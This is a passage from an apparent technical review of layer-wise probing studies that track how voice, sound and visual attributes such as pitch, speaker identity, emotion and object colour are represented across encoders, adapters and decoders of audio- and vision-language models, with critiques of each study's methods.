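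They also report that emotion is almost equally readable at every depth, but their data make this hard to judge. Only 16 per cent of the collection comes from corpora of emotional speech, and every other clip has the label "neutral". A probe that always predicted "neutral" would be at least about 84 per cent accurate on validation clips drawn in the same proportions. The reported peaks are 91 to 96 per cent, so accuracy has little room to vary between layers. A probe could also gain accuracy by identifying which corpus a clip came from.

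### Whisper's layers

Aldabergen, Kynabay and Kadyrov (2026), in *Layer-Wise Probing of Paralinguistic Attributes in Fine-Tuned Whisper for Kazakh Speech*, studied a small 12-layer Whisper encoder fine-tuned to transcribe Kazakh. For emotion, they used 1,381 recordings from a speech-synthesis corpus, across six labels. For speaker, age and gender, they used 806 clips from 31 people, about an hour of speech. The age and gender probes were tested on new speakers, while the speaker probe was tested on the same 31 people it was trained to tell apart.

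Emotion was hard to read in the first layers, easiest at layers 4 to 6, and harder again after that. Speaker identification was nearly perfect around layers 2 to 5 and then declined gradually. Gender classification was close to perfect at almost every layer. Age classification scores varied moderately across layers, and the class-balanced scores were highest around layers 7 and 8.

A Friedman test, which checks whether some layers do consistently better on the same test items, found a clear effect for emotion and a weaker one for speaker identity (p = 0.005). But the effect sizes were small: Kendall's W, which would be 1 if the layers ranked in the same order on every item, was 0.031 for the linear emotion probe. The middle-layer peak is therefore detectable, but the best layer varies greatly from clip to clip.

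The tests found no significant layer effect for age or gender, but this is only weak evidence that depth makes no difference, because the test set was small. The published statistics imply about 80 test clips for these attributes (for age, 18.0 divided by 11 × 0.020), and a test set with a fifth of the 31 people would have about six speakers. Aldabergen and colleagues did not probe the original Whisper, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning moved the peaks.

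Some attributes are easiest to read at later layers in larger versions of Whisper. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) probed the 32-layer encoder of Whisper large-v3 and found that probes identified accent best at layer 22, with 97.0 per cent accuracy, and distinguished clean from noisy recordings best at layer 27, with 90.0 per cent. Both attributes could be useful for transcription, because accent and noise change how a word sounds.

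Exact pitch, by contrast, becomes harder to predict in the later layers of standard Whisper. *Speaking Clearly* (2025) used a penalised linear regression to predict the pitch of the voice at each moment in Mandarin recordings. From layer 6 onward, the correlation between predicted and true pitch fell from 0.78 to 0.58, so the share of pitch variation that the predictions can account for (the squared correlation) dropped from about 61 to 34 per cent. Transcribing Mandarin requires some pitch information because pitch distinguishes words, but the model probably needs only the tone, such as rising or falling, and not the frequency in hertz. In a simplified Whisper that the paper proposes for speech compression, the correlation stayed near 0.76 at every layer, so greater depth does not always bring this loss.

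### CLAP and the physical properties of sound

Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, tested whether an encoder trained on descriptions keeps information about a sound's physical properties. They probed only the final vector of 512 numbers, so their results describe the encoder's output, not its earlier layers. For each attribute, they made a separate copy of the data and varied only that attribute at random. For example, they added up to two seconds of artificial reverberation, or set the loudness to a random level within a 30-decibel range.

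Linear probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.92 for both reverberation time and loudness on recordings of 110 English speakers, with different speakers in the training and test sets. On two collections of full music mixes, they reached 0.76 and 0.77 for reverberation time and 0.76 and 0.90 for loudness.

The linear probes failed to predict the spectral centroid, a sound's energy-weighted average frequency. Their $R^2$ was below −1 on three of five datasets, while small nonlinear probes did well. Martel and colleagues conclude that CLAP stores the centroid along a curve that no single direction can capture. But curvature can't explain scores this low. A linear probe can always predict the mean, which gives an $R^2$ of about zero, so one fitted properly on tens of thousands of training clips should not score far below that.

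The fitting procedure is a more likely cause. The target runs to thousands of hertz, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling it. The optimiser changes each weight by only about 0.001 per step, so 100 passes through the roughly 35,000 speech clips in batches of 256 would move a weight by about 14 at most. Only the two largest datasets, which allowed the most steps, scored above −1. When the researchers expressed the same centroid in semitones, which gives much smaller numbers, the linear probe reached 0.75 on speech.

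In their comparison with other encoders, linear probes predicted loudness from Whisper with an $R^2$ of 0.97, but from wav2vec 2.0 and the large WavLM with an $R^2$ of about zero. These two models rescale every recording to the same variance before the first layer, which removes its overall level, so no probe at any depth could recover it. Encoders trained with the same objective can also differ in how well linear probes predict loudness. Two CLAP versions from 2022 and 2023, which share an objective but differ in architecture and training data, scored 0.54 and 0.93.

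*AllMusicCaps* (2026) trained a CLAP model for music on outputs from the final layer, the middle layer or all 12 layers of an existing encoder. Probing scores were comparable for the final layer and for all layers combined, but combining them raised the score on a test of musical similarity by 8.7 percentage points.

### VoxParadox and its probes

In ordinary recordings, the words often match the voice, since people tend to say sad things in a sad tone. Pang and colleagues built VoxParadox to break this link. GPT-4o wrote the false claims for its 2,000 clips, and three commercial speech synthesisers read them.

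The researchers set the correct label differently for each group of tasks. For age and gender, they chose synthetic voices described as having the required attribute. For intonation, they specified the pitch contour directly. For emotion, they played the clips backwards so that a separate classifier could not follow the words, and kept only the clips it labelled correctly. For pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, they used signal processing to make a lower and a higher version of a single utterance, then joined the three versions in random order. The task is to identify that order.

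The researchers accepted a clip only if Whisper transcribed it without error. They also asked people to judge the voices in a sample of 200 clips. Overall, 80.9 per cent of the answers matched the intended attribute, but only 60.9 per cent did for emotion and 56.2 per cent for intonation, so the labels for those two attributes are less clear than the rest.

The main probing experiment used Audio Flamingo 3, an open audio-language model with an encoder derived from Whisper. Pang and colleagues saved the hidden states of every second layer in the encoder and decoder, averaged them over the audio positions and trained a three-layer perceptron on each task. The main curves come from these nonlinear probes, but linear probes did nearly as well.

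Linear probes recovered pitch, volume, speed and vocal range more accurately from early or middle encoder layers than from the final one. Accuracy on several tasks then dropped again at the adapter. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy for these attributes similarly peaked in the early to middle layers, and in HuBERT it also declined with depth. With 200 clips per task, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring layers are weak evidence of a real change.

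CLAP was the exception, as its accuracy stayed level or rose towards the last layer. Pang and colleagues attribute this to CLAP's training, which does not push each position towards a particular word. That is plausible, but their CLAP encoder also has a different architecture and far fewer layers, and they did not test the effects of these differences separately.

The four comparison tasks test for order as well as pitch or loudness. Low-medium-high and high-medium-low contain the same three segments, so after mean pooling a probe can tell them apart only if the encoder has combined each segment's pitch with its place in the sequence. A drop in probe performance in later layers could therefore mean that the encoder has lost the pitch, the order or the combination. The regression in *Speaking Clearly* avoids this ambiguity because it predicts pitch at each position, and its decline after layer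 6 suggests that pitch itself becomes harder to read.

### Could the probes be reading the words?

The false spoken claims in VoxParadox mislead a model that relies on the words. A probe, however, trains on the true labels, and in four of the ten tasks the false claim reveals the true label. The script templates use only two labels each for age (young, old), gender (male, female) and intonation (rising, falling). A speaker who claims to be old must be young, even though the sample question offers four age groups. The emotions come in two fixed pairs, happy with sad and angry with neutral, so a speaker who claims to be happy must sound sad. A probe could learn to map each claim to the other label in its pair, and in principle score 100 per cent without any information about the voice. Pang and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

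Speaker counting has a different shortcut. Every turn in a conversation comes from a new voice, so a probe could predict the number of speakers from the number of turns, or just from the length of the clip.

Reading the words helps a probe much less in the comparison tasks, because the order of the segments is random. The dataset card, *VoxParadox* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026), lists two answers that the words imply for each of these clips, and both are always wrong. The words can therefore rule out at most two of the six possible orders, which raises the chance of a correct guess from one in six to one in four. The evidence that early and middle layers do best comes mainly from these tasks, so it largely holds. Reading the words would also be easiest in Whisper's later layers, where word content is highest, so in the two-label tasks this shortcut is more likely to hide a late loss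 of voice information than to create the appearance of one.

A probe trained only on the transcripts would measure how well the words alone predict these attributes, but the paper reports no such test. The best evidence it offers instead is a replication on tasks derived from VoxCeleb2, with 2,000 examples per task. VoxCeleb2 contains natural speech by celebrities, without planted false claims about their voices. Several signal attributes were again easiest to read in early or middle encoder layers, and accuracy again dropped towards the top of the encoder or at the adapter. The overall pattern therefore does not depend on the false claims. However, the replication does not measure how much the words contributed to the original scores for age, gender, emotion and intonation, and it covers only Audio Flamingo 3.

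### Why speaking style peaks late

Koduru and colleagues' probes for speaking style, by contrast, did best late in the encoder. The two sets of results seem to conflict, but they concern different attributes, and the best layer varies widely even among encoders in the Whisper family.

| Attribute | Encoder | Most readable at | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch at each moment | Whisper | before the decline from layer 6 | *Speaking Clearly* |
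| Order of pitch, volume or speed | Audio Flamingo 3 | early or middle layers | Pang and colleagues |
| Speaker identity | Kazakh Whisper, 12 layers | layers 2–5 | Aldabergen and colleagues |
| Emotion | Kazakh Whisper, 12 layers | layers 4–6 | Aldabergen and colleagues |
| Accent | Whisper large-v3, 32 layers | layer 22 | *Beyond Transcription* |
| Clean or noisy recording | Whisper large-v3, 32 layers | layer 27 | *Beyond Transcription* |
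| Speaking style | Whisper large-v2, 32 layers | last layer | Koduru and colleagues |

Pitch is a simple property of a short piece of sound, while a happy or whispered delivery is a pattern of pitch, loudness, breath and rhythm over several seconds. Later layers can combine these cues so that a linear probe easily separates styles of delivery, even as the exact value of each cue becomes harder to recover. An encoder could lose the pitch in hertz and still distinguish a lively voice from a flat one.

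This explanation works less well for emotion, which is similar to speaking style but peaked in the middle layers of the Kazakh encoder. The two studies used different languages, recordings and model sizes, and neither tested its attribute on the other's encoder, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

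## Voice and sound through the adapter and the decoder

Some attributes of a voice survive the adapter and the decoder much better than others. In one model, probes on the last layer distinguish men from women almost perfectly but hardly distinguish individual speakers.

### Speaking style in three models

Koduru and colleagues probed for speaking style from the first encoder layer to the last decoder layer. Their recordings come from Expresso, in which four speakers read the same sentences in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. Because the sentences repeat across styles, a probe can learn little about the style from the words. The accuracies below are for the speaker held out of training, and chance is 14.3 per cent.

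The three audio-language models were Qwen2-Audio; Qwen2.5-Omni, which can also reply in speech; and Chroma, a spoken-dialogue model that can imitate a voice. Chroma has no separate adapter, and its audio encoder is followed by a 36-layer language model, a 16-layer "backbone" and a 4-layer decoder. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent, and its decoder rows for Chroma cover the backbone and the 4-layer decoder together.

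| Stage | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder layer | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Adapter output | 78.5 | 81.3 | no adapter |
| Start of decoder | 78.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Intermediate decoder layer | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Last decoder layer | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |

In all three encoders, accuracy began at around 50 per cent and peaked about two-thirds of the way up, at layers 20 to 22 of 32. For Whisper on its own, accuracy probably peaks somewhat before the last layer. Koduru and colleagues describe it as rising all the way to the last layer, but their figures are 83.5 per cent at layer 24 and 81.6 per cent at the last layer.

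The 3.5-point drop for Qwen2-Audio in the adapter row covers the encoder layers after layer 20 as well as the adapter, and those layers may account for much of it. The two identical figures below it are a single measurement, because the decoder's level 0 is its input, which is the adapter's output.

The curve is flat in Qwen2-Audio's decoder but falls by 7.6 points in Qwen2.5-Omni's, mostly in the second half. Koduru and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the adapters, which are linear in Qwen2-Audio and nonlinear in Qwen2.5-Omni. But the drop from the encoder's peak to the adapter's output is almost the same in both models (3.5 and 4.0 points), and the curves separate only inside the decoder.

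They also argue that training Qwen2.5-Omni to generate speech favored keeping style information through the decoder. The probe results don't support this, since style information fades more in Qwen2.5-Omni than in Qwen2-Audio, which produces only text. Their evidence is that Qwen2.5-Omni is far better than Qwen2-Audio at naming a speaker's tone in its answers.

Chroma has the strangest curve, with accuracy dropping from 85 to 57 per cent between the encoder and the backbone, climbing back to 80 and ending at 60. Koduru and colleagues did not probe the 36-layer language model between the encoder and the backbone, so the drop could have happened anywhere along that stretch. They left it out because centered kernel alignment (CKA) between styles was 0.98 to 1.0 there, which they took as a sign that style had collapsed. That inference is unsafe, because style was easy to read in Whisper despite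 a similarly high CKA.

The recovery to 80 per cent also makes a collapse unlikely. Koduru and colleagues suggest that the backbone reconstructs style from context. But no layer can restore information that its input lacks, and the backbone cannot infer style from the words, because each sentence occurs in several styles. Either the style information was already present at the start of the backbone, in a form or at positions that the mean-pooled probe missed, or the backbone receives it by a second route.

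CKA was an unreliable indicator of probe accuracy in the other models too. At Qwen2-Audio's adapter, CKA between styles fell from about 0.95 to 0.60, and it fell further in the decoder, but probe accuracy barely changed. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both declined. In Chroma's encoder, CKA fell from about 0.65 to between 0.03 and 0.06 near the layers where style was easiest to read. In its backbone, CKA stayed close to 1 while accuracy varied between 57 and 80 per cent.

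### Why a linear adapter cannot remove what a linear probe can read

Qwen2-Audio's adapter turns an encoder vector $h$ of 1280 numbers into a decoder input $z$ of 4096 numbers by

$$z = Ah + c$$

where $A$ is a matrix of weights and $c$ a list of offsets. Suppose $A$ has full rank, which means that it sends no vector except zero to zero. Then the matrix $A^{+} = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$ undoes it, because $A^{+}A$ is the identity.

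Take any linear probe on the encoder's output, with scores $Wh + b$. A probe on the adapter's output can use the weights $W' = WA^{+}$ and the offsets $b' = b - WA^{+}c$. Its scores are

$$W'z + b' = WA^{+}(Ah + c) + b - WA^{+}c = Wh + b$$

The two probes give every clip the same scores, so they make the same predictions. Conversely, any probe on $z$ with weights $W'$ is equivalent to a probe on $h$ with weights $W'A$. A full-rank linear adapter therefore neither removes nor adds linearly readable information.

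Mean pooling does not change this, because the average of $Ah_t + c$ over all positions is $A\bar h + c$, so the argument also applies to the pooled vectors that most of these studies use.

If a probe does worse after such an adapter, the cause must be how researchers fit the probe. Suppose the encoder's output consisted of two independent numbers, $x$, which depends on the words and has a standard deviation of 10, and $y$, which depends on the speaker and has a standard deviation of 1. The researcher standardises both before fitting the probe, so $y$ then varies as much as $x$.

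Now suppose the adapter outputs $x+y$ and $x-y$. No information is lost, because half the difference between the outputs is $y$. But almost all the variation in both outputs comes from $x$, and standardising them cannot make $y$ prominent again. To reproduce the old scores, the probe needs two weights, each about five times as large as the old weight on $y$, so the penalty on squared weights grows about fiftyfold. Fitting will therefore produce smaller weights, and the probe may make more mistakes about the speaker.

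The argument has a practical limit, because a matrix can have full rank and still shrink some directions by a factor of thousands. Rounding errors could then obscure the information in those directions. None of the probing studies reports how much Qwen2-Audio's adapter shrinks its weakest directions.

### Words, speakers, emotions and sounds

Billa measured more attributes at fewer points in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. Ultravox also builds on Whisper, but its adapter is nonlinear and its decoder is Llama 3.1 8B. Billa used 50 words and 40 speakers from LibriSpeech, six emotions and 91 speakers from CREMA-D (a set of acted recordings), and 50 kinds of everyday sound from ESC-50. The table shows average accuracy over five random splits. The chance levels assume that all labels are equally common.

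| Attribute | Chance | Model | Encoder | Adapter | Layer 16 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word (LibriSpeech) | .02 | Ultravox | .422 | .279 | .570 | .535 |
| | | Qwen2-Audio | .270 | .242 | .506 | .471 |
| Speaker (LibriSpeech) | .025 | Ultravox | .721 | .605 | .628 | .556 |
| | | Qwen2-Audio | .980 | .961 | .665 | .589 |
| Speaker (CREMA-D) | .01 | Ultravox | .508 | .196 | .204 | .137 |
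| | | Qwen2-Audio | .880 | .816 | .725 | .556 |
| Emotion (CREMA-D) | .17 | Ultravox | .679 | .621 | .603 | .557 |
| | | Qwen2-Audio | .866 | .874 | .880 | .877 |
| Sound class (ESC-50) | .02 | Ultravox | .760 | .647 | .645 | .581 |
| | | Qwen2-Audio | .955 | .946 | .962 | .965 |

If Qwen2-Audio's linear adapter has full rank, it cannot have removed linearly readable information, yet probe accuracy changed by between −.064 and +.008 across the five rows. The largest drop, for the 91 CREMA-D speakers, is many times the variation between random splits (.003 to .009). Fitting alone can apparently lower a probe's accuracy by six percentage points on a task with many classes, so a drop of that size at a nonlinear adapter is weak evidence of a real loss of information.

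Probe accuracy fell for all five attributes at Ultravox's adapter, mostly by much more than at Qwen2-Audio's. Speaker accuracy on CREMA-D fell by .312, about five times the largest drop at Qwen2-Audio's adapter.

Retention does not include this loss because it is measured from the adapter's output. For CREMA-D speakers, retention is similar in the two models, at 70 per cent in Ultravox and 68 per cent in Qwen2-Audio. Relative to the encoder's output, however, Ultravox keeps 27 per cent of its accuracy and Qwen2-Audio keeps 63 per cent. Ultravox's accuracy falls from .508 to .196 at the adapter and then to .137 in the decoder, so 84 per cent of the total drop occurs at the adapter. In Qwen2-Audio, 80 per cent of the drop occurs in the decoder.

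Retention can also overstate the decoder's gains. Ultravox's retention score for words is 192 per cent, but much of that near-doubling only makes up for the drop at the adapter. Compared with the encoder's output, accuracy rises by 27 per cent, from .422 to .535.

In Qwen2-Audio's decoder, words become much easier for a linear probe to read and speakers much harder, while readability does not change for emotion and sound class. In Ultravox's decoder, words also become easier to read, but everything else becomes moderately harder to read, mostly in the second half.

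The language model alone cannot explain why the curves for Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox differ, because their encoders differ too. In the encoder column, speaker accuracy on CREMA-D is .880 for Qwen2-Audio and .508 for Ultravox, and sound-class accuracy is .955 and .760. Qwen2-Audio's encoder started from Whisper's weights but was trained further, which may have made it better at distinguishing voices and sounds. Billa nevertheless treats the two models as a controlled comparison with the same encoder and different language models.

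The flat emotion curve in Qwen2-Audio matches the flat curve for speaking style that Koduru and colleagues found in the same model. The same actors appear in Billa's training and test sets, but the emotion probe probably did not rely heavily on recognising them, because speaker accuracy fell from .816 to .556 between the adapter and the last layer while emotion accuracy did not fall.

### How other adapters lose information

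In a multilayer perceptron, information can disappear at the nonlinear step. One common nonlinear function replaces every negative number with zero, so −2 and −5 both become 0. If the representations of two speakers differ only in that number, the adapter makes them identical and no later layer can tell the speakers apart. Ultravox's adapter uses SwiGLU, a gated function that multiplies numbers in pairs. When one number in a pair, the gate, is close to zero, the other has almost no effect.

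A nonlinear adapter can also keep every input distinct but rearrange the classes so that no flat boundary separates them, in which case a linear probe fails. Billa's measurements include only linear probes, so they cannot distinguish between these two cases in Ultravox.

Adapters that shorten the sequence can lose information even if every step is linear. Suppose an adapter averages neighbouring vectors in pairs, and one number in each vector stands for pitch. A step from 100 to 200 hertz and a step from 200 to 100 both become 150, so that number no longer shows whether the pitch rose or fell. Other adapters join several vectors end to end before mapping them to the decoder's width. If one joins four vectors of 1,280 numbers and maps the resulting 5,120 numbers to 4,096, it must erase at least 1,024 independent directions, and training determines which ones.

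Mean-pooled probes can miss this kind of loss entirely. If the number of vectors is even, averaging neighbouring vectors in pairs doesn't change the average over the whole clip, so a pooled probe gets the same input before and after this step.

These adapters do not always remove information. Jo and colleagues used a four-layer transformer as the adapter between several audio encoders and Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. They trained it on transcription, sound captioning and emotion recognition. On their tasks other than transcription, linear probes did better after the adapter than on the encoder's output, and most of the gain remained at the final decoder layer. A transformer can combine evidence from different moments, and this training rewarded doing so for emotions and sounds.

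Results for emotion and intonation are also fairly reassuring. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) used recordings in which one speaker says the same or nearly the same words in different ways. They trained linear probes on the encoders and adapter outputs of four models, with randomly initialised encoders as a baseline.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, both kinds of information were still readable after the adapter. Probes distinguished questions from statements with 71 to 81 per cent accuracy, 19 to 26 points above the baseline, and classified four emotions from the VESUS corpus with 69 to 72 per cent accuracy. DeSTA2.5-Audio has a Q-Former, so even a type of adapter that can compress heavily may keep emotion readable.

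The fourth model, Phi-4-multimodal, lost emotion information earlier, before the adapter. On VESUS, emotion probes never exceeded 52 per cent accuracy in the encoder and did worse than the random baseline, so the adapter had little emotion information to pass on. After the adapter, probes could still distinguish questions from statements with 79 per cent accuracy.

A single adapter can also affect some attributes more than others. Emotion remained readable after Audio Flamingo 3's adapter, but Pang and colleagues found that tasks comparing the pitch, volume or speed of several segments became harder there.

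### A decoder without an encoder

In Gemma 4 12B, the first decoder layers have to process sound as an encoder would. Rahul and colleagues probed all 49 levels of the decoder on the TIMIT sentences and found that probe performance peaked first for pitch and loudness, then for speaker attributes, then for speech sounds. Self-supervised speech encoders show much the same order.

The table gives $R^2$ for pitch and loudness, accuracy for speaker identity, and macro-F1 for the rest. Voicing is whether the vocal cords are vibrating at a given moment. A near-peak range is an unbroken run of layers scoring at least 95 per cent of the peak.

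| Attribute | Peak score | Peak layer | Near-peak range | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | .93 | 4 | 3–4 | .24 |
| Loudness | .94 | 5 | 2–7 | .03 |
| Speaker identity | .997 | 6 | 3–8 | .004 |
| Voicing | .87 | 7 | 2–13 | .62 |
| Gender | .998 | 8 | 1–33 | .998 |
| Speech sound (phone) | .65 | 11 | 8–11 | .08 |

The ranges of most stages overlap, although the peak layers alone suggest a neat sequence. At layer 8, the probes for speaker identity, voicing, gender and speech sounds all score within 5 per cent of their best. Only widely separated stages are clearly distinct, such as pitch, whose range ends at layer 4, and speech sounds, whose range begins at layer 8.

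The criterion for the ranges is also looser for tasks with a high baseline. For word starts, a layer that scores 95 per cent of the peak has only about 87 per cent of the peak's advantage over the baseline. For speech sounds, where the baseline is close to zero, the two percentages are nearly the same.

The range for gender stops at layer 33, so the score must have dipped below about .95 at layer 34, yet it is back at .998 at the last layer. The dip may be due to the instability that Rahul and colleagues saw in other deep-layer probes.

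Word starts, like speech sounds, were easiest to detect at layer 11. A probe could succeed at this by detecting any change from one sound to the next, so Rahul and colleagues set a second task in which the probe had to distinguish sound changes at the start of a word from those inside one. It reached a macro-F1 of .85 at layer 11, against a baseline of .43. The probe is therefore unlikely to be detecting only sound changes, though it may still have used stress or the sounds that typically begin English words.

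The weakest result was for dialect. On TIMIT's eight US dialect regions, the probe's score peaked at .25 at layer 10, compared with a baseline of .035.

### Why speaker identity can vanish while gender remains

The speaker probe chooses among the 462 people in TIMIT's training set, each of whom reads ten sentences. In each fold, it is trained on eight of each person's sentences and tested on the other two. The 99.7 per cent at layer 6 is therefore a closed-set score, which covers only these 462 voices. A more general test could use pairs of clips from people outside the training set and predict whether both clips have the same speaker, but neither Rahul and colleagues nor Billa did this.

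Accuracy then falls to 1.6 per cent at layer 24 and 0.4 per cent at layer 48, against a chance level of 0.2 per cent. A probe that could detect only gender would do about as well as the probe at layer 48. If it named the same man for every male voice and the same woman for every female voice, it would be right for 20 of the 4,620 sentences, or 0.43 per cent. At the last layer, the probe may therefore detect almost nothing about the speaker beyond gender.

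The two attributes differ partly because speaker identity is harder to classify than gender. The gender probe learns one boundary from thousands of sentences, while the speaker probe has to learn hundreds of fine distinctions from eight examples of each voice. If the decoder makes differences between voices smaller relative to differences between sentences, the speaker probe will fail long before the gender probe does.

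This also makes it hard to compare the fall in Gemma with the smaller falls in Billa's models. Billa's probes had about 52 training clips per speaker on LibriSpeech and 65 on CREMA-D, and far fewer speakers to choose from. All three decoders make speakers harder to identify, but the figures don't show that Gemma's decoder loses more speaker information than the others.

The macro-F1 for speech sounds falls from .65 at layer 11 to .13 at layer 24, even though the sounds matter for recognising words. The decoder has probably combined them into words by then and no longer needs to keep them separate. An attribute can thus become hard to read after the decoder has used it. The more common explanation for such losses is that a decoder keeps what helps it predict text and drops the rest, which doesn't easily account for speech sounds.

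Jo and colleagues compared distances between voices instead of training a classifier. They divided the average distance between two speakers saying the same sentence by the average distance between different sentences from one speaker. The recordings came from a single session of IEMOCAP, a corpus in which each session pairs one man with one woman, so the ratio largely measures the difference between a male and a female voice. With the small version of Whisper as encoder, the ratio rose from 0.84 at the encoder's output to 0.90 at the end of the decoder. This suggests that the difference persists through the decoder, which agrees with the lasting gender signal in Gemma but shows little about individual identity.

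### Where the results conflict

The near-perfect gender score in Gemma's last layer was not repeated in a harder test. Peng and colleagues probed the instruction-tuned version of the model on 880 clips from two sets of recordings, training the gender probe on one set and testing it on the other. At the last layer, the probe was right 56.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

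The two studies used different versions of the model, but the recordings probably matter more. TIMIT contains clean, read speech from one project, and a probe can use any difference between its male and female speakers. A probe that must also work on a second corpus needs a difference that both share. In Peng and colleagues' test, gender became harder to read between layers 10 and 25. TIMIT may be too easy to reveal this decline, since a score can stay near its maximum while the margin between the classes shrinks.

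Both studies found pitch easiest to read at layer 4 and harder to read in the deeper layers. Peng and colleagues also report that information about accent, emotion and background scene fades between layers 10 and 25, which is consistent with where Rahul and colleagues saw most of their curves start to fall.

The evidence on Qwen2.5-Omni is more contradictory. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed the decoders of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio for age, gender and emotion in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*. Accuracy was high in layers 0 to 6, dropped noticeably at layer 7 and then fell further to near chance. Yet Koduru and colleagues predicted speaking style from the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni with 74 per cent accuracy, more than five times the chance level. Both groups averaged the hidden states over the audio positions.

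The amount of data could explain much of this. Yang and colleagues used 100 clips for each label, so a probe for a two-way attribute such as child or adult had only 200 clips. Koduru and colleagues had more than 10,000. With few examples and thousands of dimensions, a probe can fail to learn a weak signal that it would learn from a larger training set. The two studies also probed different attributes, and a whisper or a laugh changes the sound of speech far more than most emotions do.

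Yang and colleagues interpret the drop at layer 7 as the model suppressing the voice in favour of the message. A probe that predicts the purpose of a spoken command improves sharply at the same layer and does well up to layer 14. This timing gives their interpretation some support, as does Peng and colleagues' finding that accent, pitch and loudness fade between layers 2 and 11 of Qwen2.5-Omni. But even if the model suppresses nothing, a probe with 200 clips could get worse at picking out the voice because the meaning of the words starts to dominate the hidden states at layer 7.

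The model's answers are the best evidence that information about the speaker's gender is not lost. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Omni named the speaker's gender correctly for 96.5 per cent of the IEMOCAP recordings. The information must therefore reach the reply, even if a small probe cannot detect it at the audio positions in the later layers. Attention may have copied it to the question positions before it faded from the audio positions.

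A result from a newer model, Qwen3-Omni, fits this explanation. *TAC2* (2026) probed the model at the position where it is about to write an attribute, rather than at the audio positions. The probe for accent reached an area under the curve of 0.99, where 1 means it ranks every example correctly and 0.5 is chance.

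## Objects, colour and layout from the vision encoder to the last decoder layer

Probe accuracy mostly changes less across the layers for visual attributes than for vocal ones. In the vision-language models that Billa tested, a linear probe identified the type of object in a photograph at least as well from the last decoder layer as from the adapter's output, but in both speech models, speakers became harder to identify. Accuracy appears to drop more for dog breeds and object positions, though some of these apparent losses come from where researchers placed their probes.

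### What the encoders make readable

SigLIP, like CLIP, learned to match images with captions, but with a different loss function. DINOv2 learned from images alone. One copy of the network was trained to predict the output of another copy that received a different view of the same image. Probes have given little evidence that captions help an encoder represent facts about objects, such as their usual colour, although they would be expected to.

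Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether a probe can predict an object's usual colour from a grey picture. They collected up to five pictures of each of 708 kinds of object and labelled each kind with one of ten colours, taken from Wikidata. They then turned the pictures grey and evened out their brightness. They split the folds by object class, so a probe tested on bananas was trained without them and could not memorise that bananas are yellow. To succeed, it had to use something that grey bananas share with other yellow things, such as grey lemons or daffodils.

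On grey pictures, the probes at their best layers gave the right colour for 43.8 per cent of the objects with DINOv2, 42.4 per cent with SigLIP and 41.5 per cent with CLIP. The 95 per cent confidence interval for DINOv2 runs from 37.0 to 50.7, so this ranking means little. Always answering white, the most common label, would be right for 14 per cent of the objects. With the original colours, all the encoders scored between about 76 and 82 per cent. The effect of model size is clearer, as the score on grey pictures rose steadily from 41.8 per cent with the smallest version of DINOv2 to 48.0 per cent with the largest.

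Brightness can indicate some colours even in a grey photograph, where a lemon looks lighter than an aubergine. Without the brightness correction, the base-sized DINOv2 scored 48.6 per cent instead of 43.8. To check for other traces of colour, Chen and colleagues also converted to grey photographs in which the object had been recoloured, such as a blue strawberry. Probes could not recover the altered colour, but they could still predict the object's usual colour well above the baseline.

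The probes probably rely on what kind of thing the picture shows. The folds keep all the bananas together but can separate related objects, so a probe could learn from lettuce and spinach that leafy things are green and then apply this to cabbage. Colour predictions also tended to agree with object predictions. For most of the encoders, 55 to 65 per cent of the predicted colours matched the usual colour of the object that a second probe predicted, which is more often than they matched the correct colour. If the second probe classifies a lime as a lemon, the colour probe may well predict yellow. A smaller shortcut is that a probe could use the drawing style of the Pokémon, which the researchers selected mainly from the rarer colours, but these make up only 50 of the 708 classes (7 per cent).

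Most models in the LLaVA family pass the adapter only the encoder's second-to-last layer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Before Answering*, tried the other layers in two video models on seven benchmarks and found a better one in 13 of 14 cases. The gains were at most 3.3 percentage points, and the best layer was always among the last five. This test favours layers near the default because the adapters were trained on that layer. Still, the results show no sign of the large losses that researchers found for exact pitch near the end of Whisper's encoder.

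### When information fades in the encoder and comes back

Many developers continue to train the vision encoder while building the multimodal model. Chen and colleagues compared three encoders before and after this training, again with grey pictures. They also probed the decoder layers, averaging over the image positions. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer of each component, in per cent.

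| Model (original encoder) | Attribute | Original encoder | Encoder after multimodal training | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo (CLIP) | Usual colour | 43.9 | 36.8 | 42.7 |
| | Object, 708 classes | 65.0 | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl (CLIP) | Usual colour | 43.0 | 30.8 | 40.6 |
| | Object, 708 classes | 64.4 | 7.0 | 57.5 |
| PaliGemma (SigLIP) | Usual colour | 43.3 | 42.9 | 43.2 |
| | Object, 708 classes | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.9 |

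PaliGemma's encoder barely changed. In mPLUG-Owl, object recognition almost disappeared in the encoder and then recovered, mostly at the adapter, which resembles a Q-Former. The first decoder layer added little.

The decoder receives the picture only through the encoder, so any information about the object that a probe recovers from the decoder must already have been in the encoder's output. Blank images gave scores near the baseline, so the decoder was not supplying the answers without using the picture. The 7.0 per cent therefore shows that a linear probe on averaged patch vectors could not recover information that was present.

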